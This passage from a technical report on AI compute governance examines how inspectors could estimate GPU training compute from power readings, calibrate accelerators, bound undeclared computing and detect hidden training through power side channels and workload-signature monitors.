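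These pauses cause problems for the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause at once, the whole site's power swings sharply, and that these swings are growing. Data centre operators and chip makers have therefore started to smooth the power draw. Some of their methods use extra energy, which makes the site appear to be computing more than it is.

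Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that Meta uses to smooth power draw. It runs meaningless multiplications on the tensor cores and can bring a GB200's draw to nearly 800 watts. The program runs all the time but backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the real job needs the cores. It slows training by less than 3%, and developers can turn it on with a single setting. On a large training cluster, it eliminated the power swings caused by training.

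NVIDIA has built power smoothing into its hardware. On the GB200, operators can set a minimum power draw and limit how quickly the power changes. The newer GB300 systems add capacitors to the rack's power supply, which charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. NVIDIA says this power supply can reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* also describes a "power burner" that keeps a GPU's power draw constant for a while after its work stops, then lowers it gradually if the work does not resume. Utility Dive reports that the system also limits power at the start of a job and then raises the limit step by step.

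Capacitors and burners affect an inspector's estimate differently. Capacitors store energy only briefly, so apart from small losses they don't change a month's total, but they do hide the pauses from a meter on the grid side of the power supply. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Starts to Tackle GPU Power Smoothing with the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes a comparison of the GB200 and GB300 running the same language model. The power going from the power supplies to the computers looked similar, but the power drawn from the grid was much flatter on the GB300.

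Burners and filler programs increase total energy use. Suppose the H100 that averaged 588 watts now draws a constant 700 watts because filler work occupies every pause. It uses 19% more energy for the same training, so an inspector who calibrated the chip without the filler would overestimate the training compute by 19%.

If inspectors expect an operator to run filler work to keep its power draw steady, the operator could also hide undeclared jobs by running them in place of the filler, without changing the meter reading. This would probably be harder than running filler, because Meta's filler program barely uses the chip's memory, while a real job would have to load its data and could delay the main job.

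### Operations that the law does not count

Meta's filler consists of real multiplications, so even a perfect count of the chip's operations would include it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that every operation the chip executes uses energy, whether or not the model needs it. But a developer who calculates training compute as six operations per parameter per token counts only the operations the model requires.

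Developers sometimes run unnecessary operations because doing so is faster. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to only a few sub-networks, or "experts", and some experts receive more tokens than others. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* compares two ways of handling this on a B300. One processes exactly the tokens each expert receives. The other gives every expert the same amount of space, 25% more than the average expert needs, and does the arithmetic for the empty space too.

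The padded method was faster for small jobs despite the extra arithmetic, because its evenly sized multiplications suit the hardware better. It was still faster when the 16 experts had about 4,000 rows of data in total, but it was slower by 8,000. At 128,000 rows, it took 29% longer than the exact method.

Recomputation can make a bigger difference. Of the six operations per parameter per token, about two run the model forwards on the training data, and about four work backwards to find how to adjust the parameters. If developers save memory by recomputing all the intermediate results, the chip repeats the whole forward pass and executes about eight operations instead of six, a third more.

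The European Commission does not count recomputation toward the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A model that required 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore be below the threshold, even if full recomputation raised the number the chips executed to about 1.07 × 10^25. An inspector who estimated the executed operations exactly could still wrongly conclude that the model was over the threshold.

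## How is a device calibrated, and does the result carry over to other devices?

Calibration means measuring a device's power draw while it runs a known workload, so that an inspector can later convert power readings into operations. Kimpson and colleagues published a detailed procedure for the A100, and an inspector could follow much the same steps on other accelerators.

### Calibrating a chip

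The inspector should first fix the chip's clock speed, because voltage changes with clock speed and the energy per operation changes with voltage. Fixing it requires permissions that the owner of a shared cluster may refuse to grant, as happened to Kimpson and colleagues. They instead recorded the clock speed during every measurement and grouped the results into 45 MHz bands so that they could compare runs at similar speeds.

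The inspector next measures the device's idle power. An A100 can idle at anything from 63 to 96 watts, and the inspector has to decide which figure to subtract later. An error of 33 watts adds up to about 0.12 million joules over an hour. At the lowest marginal energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for fp16, that is enough for 1.5 × 10^17 operations, or 14% of what the chip could do in an hour at its peak.

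The chip then has to run work whose operation count is known without relying on measurements from the chip. Matrix multiplication is convenient because the count follows from the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n by n matrices gives n² results, each of which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so the total is very nearly 2n³. For n = 2,048, this is 17.2 billion operations, and counting n additions per result instead of n − 1 changes the total by less than 0.03%.

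Kimpson and colleagues loaded the tables into the GPU's memory, then ran the multiplications back to back for about a second and a half, much longer than the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. They discarded a few warm-up runs and took the median of several measured ones. They also shuffled the order of the tests and repeated one reference test throughout, which would have revealed any drift in the card's readings as it heated up.

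To separate the energy of the arithmetic from floor power, the inspector has to vary the amount of work. Kimpson and colleagues first tried ten sizes of multiplication whose speeds differed by a factor of 60 or more. Power rose almost linearly with speed for the compute-bound sizes (R² = 0.99), but the points scattered much more widely when they included the other sizes. Each size has its own energy per operation, so a single line can't fit them all exactly. It is safer to vary how much of one job the device runs.

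The inspector can then fit a straight line to energy against operations. The slope is the marginal energy per operation, and the line's height at zero operations is the energy the device would have used anyway.

Finally, the inspector should test the line on workloads that were not used for calibration and report the error. This test can quickly expose a bad calibration. For example, an inspector who calibrated an A100 with int8 zeros would overestimate the number of operations in the language-model layer described earlier by a factor of five to six.

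### Marginal and average energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues found the slopes for an A100 using the 10-second windows described earlier. They tried six amounts of added multiplication, the largest filling 48% of the window, and ran each amount five times in random order. The marginal energy was 0.53 pJ per operation for int8 and 0.77 pJ for fp16, both with zeros as inputs.

The window always lasts 10 seconds, so every added multiplication replaces a little idle time. The slope is therefore

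marginal energy = (e − t × P_idle) ÷ c

where e is the energy the card uses during one multiplication, t is how long the multiplication takes, P_idle is the idle power and c is the number of operations. In fp16, one multiplication of the 2,048 by 2,048 tables uses about 20 millijoules. The card would have used nearly 7 of those while idling for the same time, which leaves about 13 for the arithmetic.

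The more obvious method is to divide the total energy used during the added work by its operations. This gives 0.79 pJ for int8 and 1.16 pJ for fp16, which is 0.26 and 0.39 pJ higher than the slopes, because the division charges floor power to the work. The two figures are related by

average energy = marginal energy + floor power ÷ throughput

The extra 0.26 and 0.39 pJ can be checked by multiplying them by the highest speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached in each format, 307.7 and 246.9 trillion operations per second. This gives 80 and 96 watts, within the range of idle power they measured directly. The fitted lines also matched the measured energy of windows without added work to within 0.02%.

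By the same formula, an average figure is valid only at the throughput where it was measured. If the same card did fp16 multiplication for a tenth of the time and idled for the rest, the floor's share of the energy per operation would rise from 0.39 to 3.9 pJ. The average would rise to about 4.7 pJ, while the marginal energy would stay at 0.77 pJ.

An inspector can use either figure. The average suits a chip known to have run at full load, since the inspector doesn't have to subtract the floor power. The marginal figure also works for a chip that was idle part of the time, but it requires a separate estimate of the floor power.

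### From ordinary servers to AI servers

Engineers were calibrating ordinary servers for power long before anyone wanted to count AI operations, mostly to predict power from work so they could plan the electricity supply. Compute accounting requires estimating work from power instead, and a model that is accurate in one direction can be nearly useless in the other.

At Google, Fan, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, estimated the power of thousands of servers that had no meters. They ran a set of benchmarks on each class of machine at different loads, measured the power, and fitted this curve:

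P = P_idle + (P_busy − P_idle) × (2u − u^r)

Here u is CPU utilisation, the share of time the operating system reports the processors as busy, and P_idle and P_busy are the server's power at u = 0 and u = 1. The calibration constant r is chosen to fit the curve to the measurements, and was 1.4 in their example. At u = 0.5, the formula puts power 62% of the way from idle to busy, above the straight line between them.

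Fan and colleagues checked the estimates against meters that each covered a few hundred servers. The estimates were too low by a fixed amount, mostly because the meters also covered network switches, whose power hardly changes with load. After they removed this offset, the error stayed below 1%. They were surprised that a single measure of activity worked so well. They attributed this to processors and memory causing most of the variation in power, while the other parts either varied little or varied along with the processors.

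This curve predicts power from utilisation, and it can also be reversed because power always rises with utilisation. A server whose power draw is 62% of the way from idle to busy would be at 50% CPU utilisation. The reversed estimate is less precise near full load, where an error of one percentage point in the power reading becomes about 1.7 points of utilisation. However, it gives the share of time the processors were busy, which on a GPU would have the same weakness as the busy counter.

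Unknown software was also a problem in later work on ordinary servers. *A Comparison of High-Level Full-System Power Models* cites a study by Li and John, who found that models based on performance counters were not consistently accurate without some knowledge of the software. It also cites a method by Ranganathan and colleagues for adapting a model made on one machine to another of the same family.

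For AI servers, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* fits a formula to the Brookhaven measurements and to published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers, each with eight H100s:

P = 1.86 kW + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

The 1.86 kilowatts is the idle power of the Brookhaven server. The constant β is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for convolutional image models, and x is the number of floating-point operations each server performs in one training step. On the runs used to fit the formula, its energy predictions were off by an average of 11%, compared with 27–37% for estimates from rated power. On four other runs, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 5.4%.

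The formula predicts power from operations per step, and reversing it to estimate operations from power would be too imprecise to be useful. If its logarithms are base 10, which fits the paper's worked example, going from 10^16 to 10^17 operations per step adds only about 75 watts, or 1%. An ordinary error in the power reading could therefore change the estimated operations tenfold. Measured power also differed little between workloads. Servers training GPT-3 averaged 7.67 kilowatts, and servers fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 7.73, although the GPT-3 run had 41 times as many operations per server in each step. Even with the correct number of operations per step, an inspector would still need to know how many steps the server completed to calculate its total compute.

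One of the paper's operation counts is hard to believe. It lists 6 × 10^18 operations per step for the Llama model with 13 billion parameters, with eight examples in each batch. At six operations per parameter per token, each example would have to be almost ten million tokens long. The true count may be about 2,000 times lower, but correcting it would lower the formula's predicted power by only about 3%. Such an error therefore matters little when planning a power supply, but this low sensitivity makes it hard to estimate operations from power.

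The paper also left the small-batch image training run, in which the GPUs were often waiting, out of the final fit. This is reasonable for predicting the power draw of well-tuned training, but an inspector can't leave such runs out, because an operator may well run jobs that use the chips poorly.

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (October 2026) described a much larger collection of measurements. It covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs in which a language model served requests, on four types of NVIDIA GPU, with power recorded every 100 milliseconds. They fitted separate formulas to fine-tuning and serving.

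When GPUs serve a language model, their power rises along an S-shaped curve from idle towards a ceiling as the model gets larger, the requests get longer or more of them run at once. Each type of GPU has its own idle power, ceiling and position on the curve. The median error in average power was 2.7% on the 253 runs used for fitting, and between 1.3% and 6.1% on held-out sets of runs. These are again errors in predicting power from work. Close to the ceiling, extra requests take longer to finish but barely raise the power, so the power reading gives little information about how many requests there were.

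Wang and colleagues also found that processing 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the setup. An inspector who calibrated a chip while it was processing 256 requests at once could therefore overestimate how many tokens it generates for a single user by a similar factor.

The formula for fine-tuning is closer to what accounting needs, because it predicts energy, which keeps growing with the work after power has levelled off:

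energy per token ≈ c₁N + c₂S + c₃ ÷ (tokens per step)

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and S is the length of the training examples. The first two terms account for the energy used by the arithmetic, and the third spreads the fixed energy of each step over its tokens. Wang and colleagues left out one batch size, example length or model size at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted energy close to what they measured for the omitted cases. Someone who knew the constants could in principle calculate the number of operations from the energy, but the constants depend on the hardware, the software and the model's design. For example, QLoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by storing the model in 4-bit numbers, was slower and used more energy than ordinary fine-tuning.

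Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, modeled serving differently. They found that a GPU's power tends to settle around 8 to 12 typical levels, and trained a small neural network to predict the level from the number of active requests. The median error in energy was below 5% for most setups. This model also predicts power from workload, and they fitted it separately for each combination of GPU type, language model and number of GPUs.

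The small error percentages reported for these models are errors in power or energy. None of the models has a reported error for operations estimated from power, so an inspector shouldn't treat those percentages as the accuracy of compute accounting.

### From one card to another

Calibration transfers fairly well between cards of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the highest and lowest energies per operation agreed to within 2–3%. Each card measured its own energy, so the 2–3% includes differences between the sensors as well as between the chips.

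Gregersen and colleagues saw slightly larger differences on A100s rented from a cloud company. With the same settings, their power readings sometimes shifted by up to 10 watts, about 3% of the card's 300-watt rating, when they got a different virtual machine. They blamed small manufacturing differences between chips, though sensor errors may have contributed. To avoid the problem, they ran all their later tests on one machine.

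Ujeniya and colleagues ran the same programs on 16 GPUs at once, 50 times at each power cap. Results from any one card varied by less than 5%, but the cards differed clearly from one another. One H200 drew about 10% more memory power than the others, which would be roughly 22 extra watts in the memory test, or 4% of the card's total. Efficiency also varied more at caps of 300 watts or less, so a calibration made at full power may transfer less well to a cluster with a low power cap.

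Testing a handful of cards may not show the full variation between them. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large clusters, including the 27,648 V100s of the Summit supercomputer. The V100 is two generations older than the H100. Every card in a cluster ran the same 32-bit matrix multiplication, and running times typically varied by 7–9%, excluding outliers. The slowest cards took up to 1.5 times as long as the median.

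The cause was mostly the power limit. On one cluster, Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s that were both at about 44°C and drawing close to their limit of 300 watts. Within that limit, one sustained a clock of 1,440 MHz, while the other sustained only 1,327 MHz and was 8% slower. The slower card therefore used about 8% more energy for the same arithmetic, which could not have been detected by measuring power alone because both cards drew about the same amount.

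Across a large cluster, many of these differences should cancel if the inspector calibrates a random sample of cards, but not if the operator chooses which cards to offer. Jobs that use several GPUs complicate calibration further, since the faster cards have to wait for the slowest. When Sinha and colleagues trained an image classifier on four GPUs at a time, running times varied by 22%, compared with 14% on single GPUs. For a memory-bound program that ranks web pages, the variation was only 1%.

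### Cooling, other makers and new generations

In the air-cooled clusters, card temperatures differed by 30°C or more. Temperatures differed much less among water-cooled cards, but the water-cooled V100s still varied in speed by 8–9%, about as much as the air-cooled ones. Sinha and colleagues compared separate clusters, so they did not measure how changing the cooling affects a single card. In Price's test, the older K20 became less efficient as it warmed, which suggests that an inspector should at least record the temperature.

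One of the five clusters used AMD's MI60, which gives some idea of how another maker's chips behave. The MI60s differed from one another by 7%, much like the NVIDIA cards. But a typical MI60 varied by 6% between repeated runs of the same program, while a typical V100 varied by less than 0.5%. An inspector calibrating an MI60 would therefore need more repeats for an equally reliable figure. These results describe only the spread among AMD cards, so an energy figure measured on an NVIDIA chip would still have no clear meaning for an AMD one.

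Chip models can differ from each other much more than cards of the same model do. In the memory test, an H100 drew about 350 watts to move 2.41 trillion bytes per second, and an H200 needed at least 550 watts to reach its full speed of 4.89 trillion. The H200 used roughly 22% less energy for each byte and for each of the few accompanying operations. An inspector who applied the H100's energy figures to an H200 would underestimate its work by about a fifth.

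The data sheets suggest a bigger gap between generations. An A100 running at its rated 400 watts and its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second would use 1.28 pJ per operation. An H100, at 700 watts and 989 trillion operations per second, would use 0.71 pJ. Chips don't usually reach both numbers at once, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that using the A100's figure to estimate an H100's operations from its energy use would miss about 45% of them.

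Kimpson and colleagues have not measured how energy per operation changes across generations, firmware versions or cooling systems. For an inspector who reruns the declared work on separate hardware, they assume a remaining error of 0.05 pJ per operation, and also try 0.2 pJ for hardware from another maker. The two data-sheet figures differ by 0.57 pJ, so even the 0.2 pJ assumption would understate the error for an inspector who used one generation's figure for the next.

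Software updates can also make a calibration outdated, as the NVIDIA driver setting and the PyTorch change described earlier would. It seems sensible to calibrate each type of chip separately, on several cards, and to recalibrate after any change to the driver, the firmware or the main software libraries.

### An hour on an A100

Suppose an A100 was busy for an hour and drew an average of 300 watts. It used 300 × 3,600 joules, or 1.08 million. If the inspector knows that the work was fp16 matrix multiplication, the average energy per operation was between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, depending mostly on the values. Dividing by these gives

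1.08 × 10^6 J ÷ 2.19 pJ ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

1.08 × 10^6 J ÷ 1.10 pJ ≈ 9.8 × 10^17 operations

At its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the chip could have done 1.12 × 10^18 operations in the hour, so its utilisation was between 44% and 87%. The top of this range is probably too high, because it requires 273 trillion operations per second and the fastest fp16 program that Kimpson and colleagues ran reached 246.9 trillion, or 79% of the peak. But an inspector could rule out utilisation between 79% and 87% only by assuming that nobody has a faster program.

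Differences between cards hardly affect this estimate. A 3% error would move each end of the range by 3%, but the spread in the values being multiplied already makes the top of the range twice the bottom. An unknown clock speed matters more. Kimpson and colleagues estimate from typical supply voltages that it could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

If the inspector does not know the number format, the energy per operation could be from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The same 1.08 million joules could then correspond to from 0.55 × 10^17 to 13.7 × 10^17 operations, a 25-fold range. The lowest count corresponds to an A100 multiplying fp32 numbers at close to four fifths of its peak fp32 speed, so a low count would not mean that the chip was idling.

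All of these figures assume that the chip was multiplying matrices without a pause, as it was when Kimpson and colleagues measured the average energies. A busy counter near 100% would not establish this. If the chip may have been idle for part of the hour, the inspector should subtract the floor, say 80 watts, and divide the rest by the marginal energy. The marginal energy is 0.77 pJ for fp16 zeros. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure it for the fp16 values that use the most energy, but subtracting the same 0.39 pJ for the floor from their 2.19 pJ average leaves about 1.8 pJ.

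| Average power over the hour (A100, fp16) | Operations, using average energy | Operations, using marginal energy above an 80 W floor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 W | 4.9–9.8 × 10^17 | 4.4–10.3 × 10^17 |
| 120 W | 2.0–3.9 × 10^17 | 0.8–1.9 × 10^17 |
| 80 W | 1.3–2.6 × 10^17 | none |

At 300 watts, the choice of method makes little difference, because a chip limited to 400 watts must have been working for at least about two thirds of the hour to average that much. At 120 watts, the two ranges no longer overlap. At 80 watts, the estimate from the average figures would be 12–23% of the chip's peak, even though the chip may have done no work.

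## How much computing could a power reading leave unaccounted for?

In the earlier example, an A100 that averaged 300 watts for an hour could have done between 4.9 × 10^17 and 9.8 × 10^17 fp16 operations. If the operator declares the lower figure, an inspector will want to know how much more the chip could have done with the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper limit on this unaccounted computing. They assume the inspector has a trusted power meter and a declaration of the work, but doesn't control the machine.

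These estimates assume that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the inspector would have to check it in some other way. The limit on unaccounted computing also applies only to chips the inspector knows about. Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, approaches through the electricity grid.

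### The bound as an error calculation

The energy on the meter has three parts:

energy = declared operations × their energy per operation + other operations × their energy per operation + floor energy

The inspector knows the total and the number of declared operations. For the energy per operation and the floor energy, the inspector has only the ranges found in calibration. A total is suspicious only if it is higher than the declared work could have used by itself, with every quantity at the top of its range. If the declared work and the floor were actually at the bottom of their ranges, the difference could have gone to other operations. Dividing that energy by the least an operation can cost gives the largest possible number of them:

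unaccounted compute ≤ (declared operations × spread in their energy per operation + spread in floor energy) ÷ lowest energy per operation

This is error propagation with every error set to its worst-case value. Neither a better meter nor a longer observation period would help. Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect meter, and although random meter noise averages out over time, both spreads in the formula keep growing with the work and the hours.

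Machine time sets a second limit. If the declared work needs at least 60% of the chip's time, other work can use at most 40%.

Kimpson and colleagues call the smaller of the two limits β and express it as a fraction of the machine's capacity, meaning the operations it could do in the same period at its published peak in the declared number format. A β of 1 means that the inspector can't rule out a whole extra machine's worth of computing. If the declared work takes up a share h of the capacity, then

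β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h)

Here s is the spread in the declared work's energy per operation divided by the lowest energy per operation. The term b is the spread in floor power divided by the power the chip would draw for arithmetic if it ran at peak speed and used that lowest energy per operation. The ratio γ is the peak speed of the other work's number format divided by that of the declared format. Since γ can be greater than 1, β can be too.

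### The A100 case

Declared fp16 multiplication on an A100 uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, a spread of 1.09 pJ, assuming the inspector has confirmed the number format. The measured floor ranged from 63 to 96 watts, which Kimpson and colleagues widened by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error, giving a spread of 41.2 watts. The operations that used the least energy were int8 multiplications of zeros, at a marginal 0.53 pJ each, which they lowered to 0.51 pJ to allow for statistical error.

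These values give s ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ 0.26. The A100's int8 peak is twice its fp16 peak, so γ = 2. As the declared work increases, the energy limit rises because there is more work whose energy use is uncertain, and the time limit falls because less of the machine is free. The two limits are equal when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16.

Over an hour, the declared 42% of capacity is about 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The spread in their energy is 0.52 million joules, and the spread in floor energy adds 0.15 million. The combined 0.66 million joules is enough for another 1.3 × 10^18 operations at 0.51 pJ each, nearly three times the declared amount. The remaining 58% of the hour is just long enough to run them at the int8 peak.

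The worst case depends on what the other work could be. If it also has to be in fp16, the worst case falls to 0.66, because each operation uses more energy and the chip runs fewer of them per second. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if the concern is training an advanced model, which they think is highly unlikely to use int8. The assumption may be weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point formats. If instead the chip can run no faster than it did in their tests, the worst case falls to 0.91, but an inspector can't rule out faster software.

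Perhaps no single job can reach all of these extremes at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested how large the gap could be in practice. On a second A100, they ran pairs of 10-second tests with the same number of declared operations and nearly the same total energy. In one test the chip idled for the rest of the time, and in the other it did additional work. The most additional work that the energy reading did not reveal was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when the declared work took up about 22%. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work. The worst case under these test conditions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

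Even the lower figure would be a serious problem for an inspector, because a chip declared to be at 22% utilisation could have done almost three times as much computing as the operator said.

### What narrows the range

An inspector can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or making assumptions about the other work and the state of the chip. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

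| Added knowledge or assumption (A100) | What changes | β at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings, with the declared number format confirmed | – | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work and knows the clock | spread in energy per operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Any other work resembles two measured transformer blocks | lowest energy per operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
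| The chip had a program and data loaded throughout | spread in floor power falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The inspector can replace the calibrated range with a direct measurement by re-running the declared work on their own hardware with the same data. The remaining 0.05 pJ is the assumed difference between the two machines. β would be 0.29–0.32 with the differences found between A100s, and about 0.54 with the 0.2 pJ assumed for another maker's hardware.

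Re-running cannot reveal anything about work the operator did not declare, so the third row relies on an assumption about that work. Multiplying zeros computes nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues used the language-model layer (a transformer block) described earlier, which they had tested in two configurations. The lower-energy configuration used about 2.5 pJ per operation, so the same spare energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

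This assumption makes the biggest difference and has the least evidence. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that two configurations of one layer do not establish the minimum energy needed for useful work. Their fp16 tests suggest that the minimum could be lower, at roughly 1.8 pJ for ordinary random numbers. Using that figure and the fp16 peak in the formula raises β from 0.071 to about 0.10.

The last row excludes the idle draw of a cold card with no program loaded, because a chip running declared work can't be in that state. This raises the lowest possible floor by about 10 watts. On its own, the change would reduce β only from 1.16 to 1.12, but it matters more once the other uncertainties are small. Uncertainty about the floor still accounts for about two thirds of the final β of 0.059. If a trusted sensor could measure the floor directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

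### Why the clock matters so much

The 0.34 in the second row holds only if the inspector re-runs the work at the operator's clock speed, because an unknown clock speed could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

If the re-run uses 2.19 pJ per operation, but the operator's chip might have run at a slower clock and a lower voltage, the original work could have used as little as 1.46 pJ per operation. That leaves a spread of 0.73 pJ, two thirds of the inspector's initial 1.09 pJ. β is still about 1, so re-running the work has helped very little.

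An inspector could learn the chips' clock speed in three ways. Each chip could report it in a form that the operator can't alter, the facility could lock all its chips to one speed, or an antenna near the rack could detect it, since a circuit emits radio waves at the frequency at which it switches. The clock speed would also give the voltage, because each type of chip has a fixed table relating the two. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready for use. For now, an inspector can't achieve the figures in the lower three rows of the table, so the top row gives the practical figure.

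Even 1.16 may be too low, because Kimpson and colleagues couldn't vary the clock in the tests that produced the fp16 range. An operator who can might get a wider range of energy per operation than they measured, and perhaps a lower minimum.

### How far the A100 figures reach

All the measurements come from the built-in energy counter of one GPU model, with one driver version on one cluster. A treaty inspector's meter on the power feed would have a wider floor range, which would raise β. The formula should apply to other chips, but its numbers would have to be measured again.

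The bound also covers only a single device. In a data centre, the operator decides how to divide the declared work among the chips, and that division affects how much time and energy are left for other work. So multiplying the A100 result by the number of chips may give the wrong answer.

A rough calculation still shows why a small β can matter. The cluster of 38,000 H100s described earlier performs 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, so its capacity over that period is about 2.9 × 10^26. If every chip behaved like the A100, the first row of the table would leave up to 2.9 × 10^26 operations unaccounted for at that utilisation. The last row would leave about 1.4 × 10^25, which is only about 5% of capacity but still more than the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

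### What kind of work ran

The bound uses only total energy, not how power changes from moment to moment. Kimpson and colleagues point out that, without further knowledge of how the chip behaves, those changes add nothing to an estimate of how much it computed. They can still show a good deal about what kind of work the chip was doing, because different jobs draw power in different patterns.

Training has a particularly recognisable pattern. After the forward and backward passes, the chip adjusts the model's parameters in an optimiser update, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip's current dips during this step, probably because memory speed limits how fast it runs.

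In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Their software first classifies each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classifies the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models not used to develop it, compared with 55% for always guessing training, the most common class.

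Very fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256, because nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz.

The 97% figure comes from fairly controlled conditions. Each recording contained one job running in a loop, and every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update. The inference recordings covered only the prompt phase, with no token generation. All the recordings came from the same card, so it is unclear how well the method would work on another.

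*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides some evidence that such patterns carry over between chips. Its classifier used nine readings from NVIDIA's driver, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. When the classifier was trained on readings from one data-centre GPU and tested on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. A classifier trained on readings from a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. However, a treaty inspector couldn't rely on such driver readings.

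Neither result helps measure the amount of computing. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes in current, and they designed their software to ignore the overall size of the signal. A recording could therefore show that a chip is training without showing whether it is drawing 300 watts or 600.

### Looking for training at the building's meter

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, so recognising training from a power meter further away would be useful. This may be possible because all the chips pause together to exchange results, which makes the site's power fall and rise roughly once a second.

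Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data-centre power. In each simulation, one main job used 90% of the computing power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The rhythm of a real run drifts because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down for many reasons. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

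The method detected at least 96% of the main training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a training run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly regular rhythm, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Rack readings taken once a minute, like those of Latif and colleagues, would not help.

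If an inspector checked every five-minute recording separately, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. A rule that combined evidence from the whole day's recordings raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model and have not checked it against real power data. The method also detects any regular rhythm of the right speed, including one that large batches of inference could produce or one that comes from the hardware. On a real A100, the card's power management caused a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. The method can also miss a rhythm if power-smoothing equipment flattens it before it reaches the building's meter.

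Deliberate concealment can reduce detection in all of these studies, though it usually slows the operator down or makes training less efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that power, heat and network measurements would give only "some clues" about what a data centre is doing. It would combine them with measures such as cameras, inspectors and mechanisms built into the chips.

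### Checking work against a recorded signature

A classifier needs examples of training, and it can fail on kinds of work missing from its examples. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that inspectors instead get temporary access to the operator's chips, record the signatures of the permitted workloads, and later look for anything that doesn't match.

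Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of current recordings. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference, all with a small, 168-million-parameter language model. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work alone, which scores how unusual each five-second stretch of current looks. Kimpson then used a second set of recordings to set a threshold that 5% of their declared stretches exceeded. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive stretches, starting a second apart, exceed the threshold.

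The check flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing undeclared training, although it had been given no examples of such training beforehand. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training during declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a period to show much. Kimpson estimates that the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. The test day also included no declared prompt processing. In a cluster of 38,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every eight hours would add up to more than 4,000 an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the signals.

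The results also depend on a complete reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but an inspector would notice the problem.

A less obvious mistake had worse effects. Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to fit the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The model therefore scored idling as very unusual, which raised the threshold so far that training no longer exceeded it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, but it would have appeared to work perfectly because it also raised no alarms on declared work.

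The reference recording must also contain only permitted work. If training takes place while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal, again without any visible sign of failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and later test the monitor with known training. One such test would have revealed the problem with the raised-threshold monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The known training should resemble the declared work as closely as possible, because a partly damaged monitor may still detect training that looks very different from that work.

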